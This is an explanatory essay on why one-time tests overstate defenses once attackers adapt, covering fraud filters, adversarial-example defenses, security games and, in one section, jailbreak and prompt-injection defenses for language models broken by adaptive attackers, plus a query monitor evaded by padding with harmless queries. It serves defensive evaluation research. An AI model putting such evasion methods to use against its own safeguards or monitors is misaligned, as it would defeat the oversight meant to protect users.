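# One-time tests and adaptive equilibria in measuring offense-defense advantage

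## What a one-time test measures, and what changes when attackers respond

The offense-defense balance is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. The idea comes from the study of war, where it first meant only how hard it is for a state to take territory by defeating the army that holds it. Writers on cybersecurity and other conflicts have since borrowed it. In this wider use, the balance has a meaning only relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors, since a country can be very hard to invade but easy to hack. This is why Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, sometimes prefer to speak of "an" offense-defense balance.

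People who pay for defenses usually ask how much a new defense helps. The usual test is to run the defense against the attacks in use at the time and count how many get through. The result is a snapshot measurement, which describes a single moment. Attackers who notice the defense may change their method, pick another victim, spend more or give up, and a test that ends before they respond cannot record these changes.

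### Snapshot value and adapted value

Write $L(d,a)$ for the average loss the defender suffers when defense $d$ meets attack $a$. Here $a$ covers everything the attacker chooses, including how much effort to make and whether to attack at all. Suppose the defender replaces an old defense $d_0$ with a new one $d_1$ while attackers are using $a_0$. The snapshot value of the change is

$$V_{\text{snap}} = L(d_0,a_0) - L(d_1,a_0).$$

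Only the defense differs between the two terms. The adapted value lets the attacker move as well:

$$V_{\text{adapt}} = L(d_0,a_0) - L(d_1,a^*),$$

where $a^*$ is the attacker's best response to $d_1$, meaning the choice that serves the attacker best with $d_1$ in place.

Which of the two is larger depends on what the attacker wants. Take an attacker who wants exactly the loss the defender fears, and who pays nothing to attack. For this attacker $a^*$ is simply the attack that does the most damage against $d_1$, so

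$$L(d_1,a^*) \ge L(d_1,a_0),$$
$$\text{and therefore}\quad V_{\text{adapt}} \le V_{\text{snap}}.$$

A new defense's value in a one-time test is an upper bound on its value after attackers adapt. The two values are equal if the old attack is still the best one available. Otherwise the gap can be any size, and the adapted value can be negative, for instance if the new defense has a vulnerability that the old one lacked.

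Most attackers do pay, though. They maximize their gain minus their cost $c(a)$, and the attack that wins on that measure need not be the most harmful. Doing nothing is always an option: it costs nothing and harms nobody. If $d_1$ makes every attack unprofitable, the attacker stops, $L(d_1,a^*)$ is zero, and the defense is worth more than the test showed. There is a limit to this pleasant surprise when the attacker gains exactly what the victim loses. In that case $a^*$ must leave the attacker at least as well off as carrying on with $a_0$, and rearranging that condition gives

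$$V_{\text{adapt}} \le V_{\text{snap}} + c(a_0) - c(a^*).$$

So the snapshot can understate the defense by no more than the attacker saves by switching to something cheaper. (With attackers who gain much less than they destroy, the limit is looser.)

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) states both halves of this result in words. Risk analyses overstate the benefit of a defensive measure if they ignore terrorists' ability to switch targets or methods, and understate it if they ignore deterrence. The review traces the problem to a common formula, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, which treats the three factors as independent. An intelligent adversary looks for places where vulnerability and consequence are high, so hardening a target also changes the threat, and simply multiplying the three factors no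 longer gives the risk.

### A filter with several values

Suppose a successful fraud is worth 100 to the attacker and costs the victim 100. Each attempt costs the attacker 20. Without a filter, half the attempts succeed, and a new filter cuts that to 15%. The table gives averages per attempt the attacker would have made.

| Situation | Success rate | Attacker's cost | Attacker's profit | Victim's loss | Fall in loss |
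|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 50% | 20 | 30 | 50 | – |
| Filter, same attack (the test) | 15% | 20 | −5 | 15 | 70% |
| Filter, attacker quits | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Filter, attacker buys a workaround | 45% | 30 | 15 | 45 | 10% |

The test measures a 70% fall in losses. An attacker who cannot get around the filter now loses 5 per attempt on average and quits, so losses actually fall by 100%. If spending 10 more per attempt restores the success rate to 45%, the attacker still makes 15 per attempt on average and continues, so losses fall by only 10%. In money, the filter's snapshot value is 35, but its adapted value is 50 if the attacker quits and 5 if the attacker spends more and continues.

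These outcomes differ because of the cost of the workaround, which the test did not measure. Attackers gain from the workaround as long as it costs less than 25 per attempt. The filter removes a tenth of the loss if the workaround costs 24 and all of it if the workaround costs 26, but the test result is 70% in both cases. If a defender could learn only one more fact about this filter, it should probably be the cost of the workaround.

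In mass-scale crime, attackers may often quit. According to *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), someone who attacks internet users en masse has to make a profit on average, and many attacks that work occasionally are unprofitable at that scale. Knowing the name of a customer's dog will occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but learning the names of a million customers' dogs costs far more than the information is worth. A list of possible attacks is therefore a poor guide to attackers' best response.

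The defender can respond in turn, so a further question is how much the filter is worth at equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. If the filter is free to run, the last row of the table is already an equilibrium. The defender keeps the filter because losing 45 is better than losing 50, and the attacker keeps the workaround.

Now suppose the filter costs the defender 8 per attempt, and the workaround succeeds half the time when there is no filter. The one-time test puts the filter's net value at 27. Once the attacker adopts the workaround, that value falls to −3, so the defender switches the filter off. The attacker then drops the workaround to save 10, which makes the filter worth running again, and the cycle repeats. If neither side can see the other's current choice, the only equilibrium is for the defender to filter one attempt in three, at random, and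 for the attacker to use the workaround nine times in ten, also at random. At those frequencies, each side does equally well with either option. The defender's total cost, including the filter, averages 50, the same as with no filter.

The same filter has a value of 27 today, −3 after the attacker responds, and 0 once both sides have settled. People who disagree about whether a defense works are sometimes judging it at different stages.

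### Attackers who try harder, or less hard

In the filter example, the attacker picks from a short list. Real attackers also choose how much effort to put in. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, model this with a probability of damage $P(a,d)$ that rises with the attacker's effort $a$ and falls with the defender's investment $d$, with diminishing returns to both. They find that when the defender invests more, the attacker may work harder to make up for the lower chance of success, or may ease off because attacking has become less worthwhile.

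For a single target the reason takes a few lines. If the attacker values the damage at $w$ and effort costs $g(a)$, the best effort satisfies $wP_a = g'(a)$, where subscripts mark derivatives: the last unit of effort must just pay for itself. Differentiating that condition with respect to $d$ gives

$$\frac{da^*}{dd} = \frac{wP_{ad}}{g'' - wP_{aa}}.$$

The bottom of the fraction is positive under Zhuang and Bier's assumptions, so everything turns on $P_{ad}$, which is the effect of extra defense on the return to extra effort. If defense makes the attacker's next unit of effort more productive, effort rises. If it makes that unit less productive, effort falls. The full effect of a little more defense on the probability of damage is then

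$$\frac{dP}{dd} = P_d + P_a\,\frac{da^*}{dd}.$$

A snapshot measures $P_d$ but omits the second term, which hurts the defender when attacker effort rises and helps when it falls. The upper bound and its exception therefore also apply to small changes. Zhuang and Bier offer their model only for qualitative insight, because its functions are often hard to estimate in practice.

The attacker's best response also depends on what the attacker will know when choosing a plan. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an example with two attack plans. Both sides believe that plan A would succeed with probability 30% and plan B with probability 60%, and that a success would kill a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from a success to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts them to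 200,000. A conventional analysis predicts with certainty that the attacker will choose plan B and recommends spending the whole budget on protecting against it.

But suppose the attacker can first investigate plan B and learn whether it will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, and the attacker goes ahead with B, and a 40% chance that it won't, and the attacker falls back on A. Protecting only against B now saves 540,000 lives on average (0.6 × 900,000), while protecting lightly against both saves 576,000 (0.6 × 800,000 plus 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000). Light protection against both is therefore better here, although the defender's estimates of 30% and 60% are correct in both versions. If the investigation could shift the odds only a little, the attacker would choose B whatever the result, and the conventional advice would be right.

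### What Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio assumes

In the study of war, Glaser and Kaufmann (1998) define the offense-defense balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* responds to critics who said that the theory had no agreed definition and that the balance couldn't be measured. If an attacker needs $3 billion worth of forces to beat $1 billion worth, the ratio is 3, and a higher ratio means defense is easier. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this definition makes the balance depend on how much the defender has invested.

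The ratio assumes that attacker and defender each choose the best strategy and force posture open to them, an assumption Glaser and Kaufmann make explicit. The definition already implies this for the attacker, because the forces an attacker needs are the smallest that would do the job, and a clumsy plan needs more. Garfinkel and Dafoe make this minimum explicit when they generalize the definition with a contest success function (a formula for the attacker's expected success given what each side invests). The short definition is easier to misread for the defender, because "deployed" could mean deployed well or badly, but under the assumption it means deployed well. The ratio therefore describes a settled state in which both sides have made their best choices, for a given amount of spending by the defender.

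France in 1940 shows how far a real contest can be from that state. The Maginot Line, a string of fortifications, covered part of the country's eastern border but stopped short of the border with Belgium, and the successful German plan depended on that gap. A test of the Line against a frontal assault would have measured its strength against a plan the Germans did not use. Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio assumes that France had placed its forces as well as it could, so the German victory over the forces as they actually stood does not directly measure that ratio either.

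### The same problem in economics

Economists know this problem as the Lucas critique. In the early 1970s, governments judged policies with large statistical models fitted to past data. Because the models forecast the next few quarters well, many economists also trusted them to predict the effects of new policies. In 1976, Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that accurate short-term forecasts don't justify that trust. The models' equations summarize how people decided under the old policy, and people decide differently when the policy changes.

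His best-known example concerns the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for output and employment to be high when inflation is high. In a simplified version of his model, producers raise output only when prices turn out higher than they expected. If average inflation is $\pi$ and producers know it, output follows

$$y_t = b\,(p_t - p_{t-1}) - b\pi + \bar{y}_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the price level (in logarithms, so the bracket is inflation), $\bar{y}_t$ is the normal level of output and $b$ is a positive constant. While $\pi$ stays the same, an economist who plots output against inflation finds a dependable slope of $b$, and it looks as though one more point of inflation buys $b$ more output. Now let the government raise average inflation by a point for good. The first term goes up by $b$ on average, the second goes down by $b$ as soon as producers understand the new policy, and output ends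 up where it was. The estimated slope was accurate for the old policy and useless for choosing a new one.

*Rational Expectations and the Reconstruction of Macroeconomics* (Sargent, 1980) illustrates the point with American football. A team gets four attempts, called downs, to gain ten yards, and a team near its own end of the field on fourth down will nearly always punt (kick the ball away). Anyone can predict next week's punts from last month's without understanding the game. If the league then allowed six downs, that prediction would be wrong however long the record behind it, because no sensible team would punt on fourth down.

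The estimate fails in these examples only because people have goals and notice that their situation has changed. Producers aren't trying to defeat the central bank. The same problem should therefore be expected wherever a defense changes which actions best serve people's goals, even if no attacker is especially cunning. Lucas thought economists could hope to predict how people would respond to a settled rule that everyone understood, but not to a series of arbitrary and unannounced decisions. Predicting $a^*$ similarly requires some idea of what attackers believe about the defense.

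### When a snapshot is the right measure

Earthquakes and tornadoes do not respond to building codes, so $a^*$ equals $a_0$ for such hazards, and Brown and Cox accept conventional risk assessment as appropriate. Analysts of natural hazards tend to have long records, though the National Research Council warns that climate change and urbanization can make old records less useful. Whether a threat responds to defenses also affects how to spend money. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) works out the best way to divide a limited budget among sites when the risk comes from chance and when it comes from an adversary. It finds that the defender should concentrate on the sites where spending has the most effect in the first case, but spread the money to reduce the potential damage at the most vulnerable sites in the second.

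A snapshot is also accurate until attackers have had time to respond. The length of that period depends on the adaptation lag, the time one side needs to respond to the other's last change. But Lucas called the hope that people would adjust slowly "both false and misleading". An income tax surcharge that is announced as temporary immediately changes how much of their remaining income people spend, because they know it will end. By the same reasoning, if a defender announces a defense six months ahead, attackers may have adapted by the time it is deployed, leaving no period in which the snapshot is accurate.

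Another argument for one-time tests is that the alternatives are often guesswork. The National Research Council recommended that the Department of Homeland Security explore game-theoretic models of attackers, but acknowledged in the same chapter that such methods were not ready for problems of realistic complexity. A measured $L(d_1,a_0)$ may be the only reliable measurement a defender has. It is worth keeping even when attackers will certainly adapt, because it tells the defender whether continuing the same attack would still be worthwhile for them, which was the first thing to establish in the filter example.

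The snapshot and the adapted value also coincide when the tester uses the attacker's best response in the test. The tester still measures only once, but $a_0$ is now the strongest possible attack against $d_1$ in particular, and the quality of the result depends on how well the tester searched for that attack.

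## Attackers who study the defense: re-testing machine-learning defenses

Machine-learning researchers have spent more than a decade searching for the strongest attack on particular defenses, often repeating one another's searches. Most of this work concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) gets them wrong. For example, changing the pixels of a cat photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice can make a classifier label it a dog.

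Researchers decide in advance how large a change the attacker may make. A common rule for small images lets the attacker change each pixel by at most 8/255 of the brightness range, about 3%. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly no matter which permitted change the attacker makes. Researchers usually assume a "white-box" attacker, who knows everything about the classifier and the defense.

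In the notation of the first section, the loss $L(d,a)$ is the share of images the classifier gets wrong. The attacker wants exactly those errors and pays nothing for them, so a test with any particular attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. Finding the exact value is usually intractable, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench*, so for most classifiers the upper bound is the best figure available. (Certified methods prove a lower bound instead.)

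### Why attacks designed earlier fail

Most attacks on image classifiers use the gradient, which tells the attacker how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. The attacker moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the error, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times:

$$x_{t+1} = \text{Proj}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x_t,y))\big),$$

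where $y$ is the correct label, $\ell$ measures the classifier's error, $\alpha$ is the step size and Proj does the trimming.

The procedure works well on ordinary neural networks because their gradients guide the search. A new defense can distort the gradients, deliberately or by accident, so that the search loses direction or stops. The altered images that would fool the classifier still exist, but the attacker needs another way to find them. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that existing attacks and their settings were all tuned on existing defenses, so there is a good chance they will do badly against a new one. A low success rate then mostly shows that the attack was tuned before the defense existed.

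### The ICLR 2018 defenses

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how common this was. They use the term "obfuscated gradients" for defenses whose design necessarily leaves an attacker without a useful gradient. Some put a step with no usable gradient in front of the classifier, such as thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros. Others add randomness, so the attacker computes a gradient for a version of the network that will not come up again. Still others pass the image through a very long computation, in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes.

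Attackers can get around each of these obstacles. If a step has no gradient, the attacker runs the defense unchanged but computes the gradient using a similar smooth function in place of that step. If the defense uses randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If it uses a long computation, the attacker can rewrite the problem in variables whose gradients behave well, or use a smooth substitute again.

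Athalye and his co-authors then re-tested the nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks broke six of those seven completely and one partially, while staying within the limits that the original papers had set on the attacker. The table shows accuracy under attack for the cases where the original test and the re-test are easiest to compare.

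| Defense | Images | Authors' test | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 (small pictures, ten categories) | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Transforming the image before classifying it | ImageNet (larger photographs) | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which "cleans" the image first | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

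The paper that introduced random resizing and padding as a defense dismissed a stronger attack that covered more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Averaging over random draws was enough to defeat the defense.

In the second row, adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training made the classifier less accurate under attack. Adversarial training means training the classifier on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. Used alone on CIFAR-10, it gave 47% accuracy in the re-test. Adding thermometer encoding appeared to raise this to 80%, a snapshot value of 33 percentage points, but accuracy fell to 30% under the adapted attack, an adapted value of −17 points. The combined model had trained against a weak attack, which left it vulnerable to a stronger one.

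In the original tests of thermometer encoding, adversarial examples made on a different model, without access to the defended one, cut its accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access cut it only to 80%. An attacker with full access can do everything that an attacker with less access can, so the best full-access attack must be at least as strong. The 80% result was therefore a sign that the testers' full-access attack was failing. An attack is also failing if it can't reach 100% success when the tester removes all limits on the size of the change to the input.

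One detector of adversarial examples failed for a reason that had little to do with adaptation. It missed examples that fooled the classifier with high confidence, even when the attacker had made them without knowing the detector existed. Testing with a better choice of existing attacks would have revealed this weakness.

### Scoring each input by its best attack

A tester with several attacks has to combine their results. Let $f(a(x))$ be 1 if the classifier is right about image $x$ after attack $a$, and 0 if it is wrong. Athalye and colleagues recommend reporting

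$$\underset{x}{\text{mean}}\;\min_{a} f(a(x)) \quad\text{instead of}\quad \min_{a}\;\underset{x}{\text{mean}}\, f(a(x)).$$

The second formula finds the attack that does best on average and reports accuracy against it. The first takes the best attack for each image separately. Suppose there are three images and two attacks:

| | Attack A | Attack B | Best attack for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
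| Image 1 | wrong | right | wrong |
| Image 2 | right | wrong | wrong |
| Image 3 | right | right | right |
| Accuracy | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Either attack alone leaves accuracy at two thirds, but an attacker who has both can fool the classifier on two of the three images, so the per-input rule gives one third. The per-input figure can never be higher than the accuracy under either attack alone. It is the right figure for a white-box attacker, who can try both attacks on a private copy of the classifier and use whichever works. If the attacker had to commit to one attack without trying either, two thirds would be the better estimate.

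Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is often small, because the strongest single attack tends to come close to the per-input result. The rule also makes defenses easier to compare, because it rules out claims that one defense is better against attack X and another against attack Y. Such claims are of little use if X is strong and Y is weak.

### Thirteen defenses with adaptive tests

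The share of new defenses that their designers had tested with adaptive attacks (attacks designed for the defense in question) rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested whether thirteen such defenses from leading conferences were robust. They got around all thirteen, usually reducing accuracy to that of a baseline model without the defense. They contacted the designers of every defense, and all agreed that the attacks worked except one group, which did not reply.

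Tramèr and his co-authors chose the thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas. Because the sample wasn't random, the result doesn't mean that every defense published at the time would have failed. But they didn't choose the defenses by outcome, and thirteen failures in thirteen attempts are hard to attribute to bad luck.

The designers' own tests had several flaws. Some designers reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. Others had the attack maximize a quantity that poorly tracked whether the classifier was fooled, so the attack could have failed even if it found the maximum. The designers' attacks were also more complicated than the ones that eventually worked, which made their failures harder to diagnose.

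No single attack would have beaten all thirteen defenses, because they failed for different reasons. One defense, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image then cause large jumps in the output, which makes the gradient useless. An attack that needs no gradient can do better. Attackers often beat defenses that try to detect altered images by making the network's internal representation of the altered image resemble that of a genuine image from another category. When a defense has many parts, defeating one or two may be enough. Tramèr and his co-authors identify six recurring themes of this kind, none of which applies to more than seven of the thirteen defenses. They conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

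"Tested with an adaptive attack" is a weak guarantee by itself, because the testers may not have searched hard for an attack that works. A defense's designers may struggle to do so, because they have just spent months trying to make it work and must now try equally hard to prove that it doesn't. Independent checks help, but they were scarce and laborious. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues counted about one paper re-testing old defenses for every ten proposing new ones. For the ICLR 2018 study, rebuilding the defenses took five times as long as attacking them.

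### The same gap in language models

The same thing has happened with defenses for language models. These defenses mostly target jailbreaks, which get a model to give harmful information it should withhold, and prompt injections, which plant instructions in material the model reads so that it acts for the attacker. Designers have usually tested these defenses against a fixed set of attacks, or with weak automated searches that didn't account for how the defense worked.

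In *The Attacker Moves Second* (released in October 2025 and published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested twelve of these defenses using attackers who had considerable resources and adapted to each defense. The attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although the original tests of most had reported attack success rates near zero. A one-time test can therefore greatly overstate how well a defense works.

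*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026) presents a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another. It compares the first attempt with later ones under otherwise fixed conditions. The attacker sees the defender's earlier responses and can change its approach, while the defender treats each round as a new conversation. Attacks succeed 0–1% of the time when only the first turn is counted, and 8.3–19.0% of the time with 15 rounds.

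Some of that increase could come from repetition rather than learning. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who learned nothing would still succeed at least once in 15 attempts about 14% of the time. The two figures don't show how much each contributed. Both matter to a defender whose attacker can keep trying, but a one-turn test doesn't measure either.

The benchmark's results also support applying the per-input rule to attackers. Pooling three attacking models uncovered up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of them found alone. Defenders with similar averages can also differ widely in a single scenario. Attackers succeeded 8.3% of the time overall against Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% against GPT-5.4, but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 7% against GPT-5.4. In the benchmark, a language model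 adapts the attacks, so the claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated probably needs qualifying, at least for attacks on other language models.

### Is the unlimited attacker realistic?

These re-tests assume a very capable attacker. Athalye and colleagues argue that it is "not meaningful" to limit an attacker's computing power artificially, and Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming an "infinitely thorough" adversary. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, reply that such an attacker may be rare. A deployed model is one part of a larger system, whose owner can watch for suspicious queries and block the accounts sending them. They cite a study of a deployed phishing detector that found few adversarial inputs, none of them made with the methods in academic papers. The attackers had used simple tricks such as blurring, cropping and misspelling.

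Eykholt and his co-authors also tested monitoring. A gradient attack on an adversarially trained classifier eventually succeeded in all 100 trials when there was no monitor. A monitor that compared each query with the last 50 caught the attacker in 93 of 100 trials, because an attacker who is refining an image sends many near-copies of it. The attack had not been designed to evade the monitor, so they then let the attacker adapt by mixing in harmless queries. The attacker succeeded in 25 trials with 35 rounds of harmless queries between attack rounds, and the success rate rose to almost 100% with more.

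In a white-box evaluation with free queries, this monitor is worthless. But it forces the attacker to send dozens of harmless queries for each useful one and guess how many the monitor remembers. A guess that is too low raises an alarm. As with the fraud filter in the first section, the monitor's value depends on whether the workaround takes more effort than the attack is worth. A success rate doesn't include that effort, which is one reason the UK AI Security Institute also records how long experts need to defeat a safeguard. Monitoring does nothing against an attacker who can practice on a private copy of the model. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, made this possible when a misconfigured server exposed its source code and security credentials.

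A related complaint is that attack papers face looser standards than defense papers. Reviewers expect a defense to survive attacks that nobody has invented yet, while an attack needs to work only once, in conditions its designers choose. Eykholt and colleagues examine a 2023 paper on evading a system that flags improper access to hospital records. The attack requires a member of the hospital staff to have full access to the detection model and to know much of the access log. But a week's log holds about 82,000 entries, and a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe only about 140 of them. Although this single example doesn't show how common the problem is, it shows that a successful attack in a paper can be as poor a guide to real losses as a successful defense.

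*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the standard test's usual limit of 8/255 makes the attacks unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors spot the altered images almost every time. That is also a one-time result, since the attacks weren't trying to avoid detection, and several of the defenses that Tramèr and his co-authors had defeated in 2020 were detectors.

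### What adversarial training has kept

Adversarial training was one of the two ICLR 2018 defenses that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and the other was a variant of it. The re-test did not overturn the claims made for either. The method chooses the network's weights $\theta$ to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\;\underset{(x,y)}{\text{mean}}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon}\ell(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big],$$

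where $\delta$ is the change to the image and $\epsilon$ is the limit on each pixel. The inner maximum is the attacker's best response, so the designer is choosing the defense by its loss after adaptation from the start. In practice a gradient attack only approximates that maximum, which is why the choice of attack during training matters so much.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks how well such models hold up. Its standard test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence and gives each one only the images that the earlier ones failed to fool, so it follows the per-input rule. Anyone can submit a stronger attack on a listed model, and the leaderboard then shows the lower score as well. It excludes defenses that are random, have no gradient or run an optimization while classifying, since Croce and colleagues know of no reliable standard test for them. These are its figures for CIFAR-10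 with the 8/255 limit:

| Model | Accuracy without attack | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Leader in March 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| Current leader, from 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2018 method scored 47% in the ICLR re-test and scores 44.04% now, so years of better attacks have lowered its score by only a few points. Researchers have since raised the best score by almost 30 points, partly with larger networks and hundreds of millions of synthetic training images. But progress seems to have slowed. The leader still ranked first according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, published in June 2026, and the newest CIFAR-10 models on the list date from 2024.

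Even here, the ranking depends on who attacks the models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a different model as the most robust, with a score of 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack adapted to that model's extra component reduces its score to 73.10%, which puts it second. The k-winners-take-all entry falls further, from 18.50% to 7.40%, and Tramèr and his co-authors reduced another model with the same defense to 0.16%.

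Adversarial training also makes models less accurate on unaltered images. Across the 98 models on this leaderboard, Bunzel finds that accuracy on these images averages 12 percentage points below the best ordinary classifier and about 7.6 points below ordinary classifiers of the same or similar design. The training protects mainly against the kind of change the model trained on and gives limited help against other kinds. Even using the kind it trained on, an attacker can still fool the current top-ranked model on more than a quarter of the test images.

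## Attackers who choose another target: security games

The attackers in the machine-learning tests had to beat one particular model, but burglars, poachers and terrorists can usually choose their targets. If a guard appears at one building, they can go to another. Criminologists use the term "displacement" for attacks moving from a protected target or method to another.

The usual mathematical model of the problem is the security game, a kind of Stackelberg game. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower observes it and then responds. The leader in a security game is a defender with too few guards to protect everything. Airport police and the US Coast Guard have used such games to schedule patrols, and park rangers have tested a related system against poachers.

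### One guard and two targets

Suppose one guard has to protect a bank and a shop. A successful robbery costs the owner 10 at the bank or 6 at the shop, and the robbers gain the same amount. A robbery fails if the guard is there. All past robberies were at the bank.

A planner who relies on past data posts the guard at the bank full time. If robbers kept to their old targets, this would cut the loss from 10 to 0. But robbers who notice the guard go to the shop instead, and the loss is 6. The snapshot value of the guard is therefore 10, and the adapted value is 4.

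The guard can do better by moving between the two at random. If the guard is at the bank with probability $p$, a robber who knows $p$ but not where the guard is today expects to gain $10(1-p)$ at the bank and $6p$ at the shop. The robber picks the larger, so the planner wants to make the larger of the two as small as possible. Raising $p$ lowers the gain at the bank and raises the gain at the shop, so the best choice is where they meet:

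$$10(1-p) = 6p, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 0.625.$$

Both targets are then worth 3.75 to a robber.

| Guard's time at the bank | Expected loss at the bank | Expected loss at the shop | Loss once robbers respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 62.5% | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 50% | 5 | 3 | 5 |

On past data, only the bank column counts, so guarding the bank full-time looks far better than guarding it 62.5% of the time. Once robbers respond, full-time guarding is the worst schedule in the table. At 62.5%, the bank is still as good a target as any other, so the snapshot and adapted values are both 6.25.

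The same reasoning works for more targets. Suppose there are $n$ targets worth $w_1,\dots,w_n$ and $m$ guards. The planner gives each target just enough coverage to bring its expected loss down to a common level $v$, which means guarding target $i$ with probability $1 - v/w_i$. These probabilities must add up to $m$, so

$$v = \frac{n-m}{\sum_i 1/w_i},$$

which gives 3.75 for the bank and the shop. Targets worth less than $v$ drop out of the sum and get no guard. A kiosk worth 3 next to the shop would change nothing, because robbers can already expect more elsewhere.

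### The general game

Defenders and attackers often value targets differently, so the general game has separate payoffs for each. Let $c_i$ be the probability that the defense stops an attack on target $i$. If it does, the defender receives a reward $R^d_i$ and the attacker a penalty $P^a_i$. If it doesn't, the defender receives a penalty $P^d_i$ and the attacker a reward $R^a_i$. The expected payoffs are

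$$U_d(i) = c_iR^d_i + (1-c_i)P^d_i,$$
$$U_a(i) = c_iP^a_i + (1-c_i)R^a_i.$$

*PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a patrol that stops an attack half the time. If the defender's payoff is 150 for stopping the attack and −50 for failing, the expected payoff is 50.

The usual solution is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The attacker strikes whichever target gives it the highest expected payoff under the announced probabilities, and breaks ties in the defender's favor. The defender anticipates this response and chooses the probabilities that maximize its own expected payoff.

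*Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (2025) gives the standard justification for resolving ties in the defender's favor, which is that the defender can break a tie by putting very slightly less protection on the target it would rather see attacked. Suppose robbers value the bank and the shop equally, at 8, while the owners' losses are still 10 and 6. If the guard spends half the time at each, robbers are indifferent. If the guard spends 51% of the time at the bank, robbers expect 3.92 there and 4.08 at the shop, so they choose the shop and the owners lose 3.06 on average. By moving the split closer to half and half, the planner can bring this loss as close as needed to 3, the average loss if indifferent robbers chose the shop.

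To find the equilibrium, a computer can take the targets one at a time and ask which coverage would be best for the defender if the attacker had to prefer that target. For target $t$ the problem is

$$\max_{c}\; U_d(t) \quad\text{subject to}\quad U_a(t)\ge U_a(i)\ \text{for all } i,$$
$$\sum_i c_i \le m,\qquad 0\le c_i\le 1.$$

Each of these is a linear program, which computers solve quickly, and the planner keeps the best answer. In the example where robbers value both targets equally, the owners lose at least 5 if the planner steers the robbers to the bank and 3 if the planner steers them to the shop, so the planner chooses the shop.

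Guards need an actual schedule, so the last step is to draw one at random so that each site is covered with the right probability. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) illustrates this with two checkpoints and three possible sites, A, B and C. A computer might pick A and B 70% of the time, A and C 15%, and B and C 15%. Sites A and B then each have a checkpoint 85% of the time, and site C has one 30% of the time.

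Police also don't know who will attack. Pita and his co-authors handle this by modeling several types of attacker, such as terrorists, smugglers and petty criminals, each with its own payoffs and an estimated probability. Having several types makes the best schedule much harder to find, but their solver took at most 80 seconds with four types.

### What attackers can see

The game assumes that attackers know the probabilities. According to *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016), the standard reason is that the defender acts repeatedly and an attacker can watch for a while before acting, so the defender can build a reputation for a particular random pattern. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) says the solution is appropriate only if attackers actually watch first. Otherwise the right model is a Nash equilibrium, as in the filter example, where neither side sees the other's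 choice.

The defender's best schedule is often the same whether or not the attacker can see it. If the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, every standard equilibrium gives the same payoffs, so 62.5% is right for the original bank and shop in both cases. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) extends the result to games with differing values, if there is a single attacker and a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of it. With several simultaneous attacks, the best schedule often depends on whether the attacker can see it, and the paper proposes a model in which the attacker sees it with some probability.

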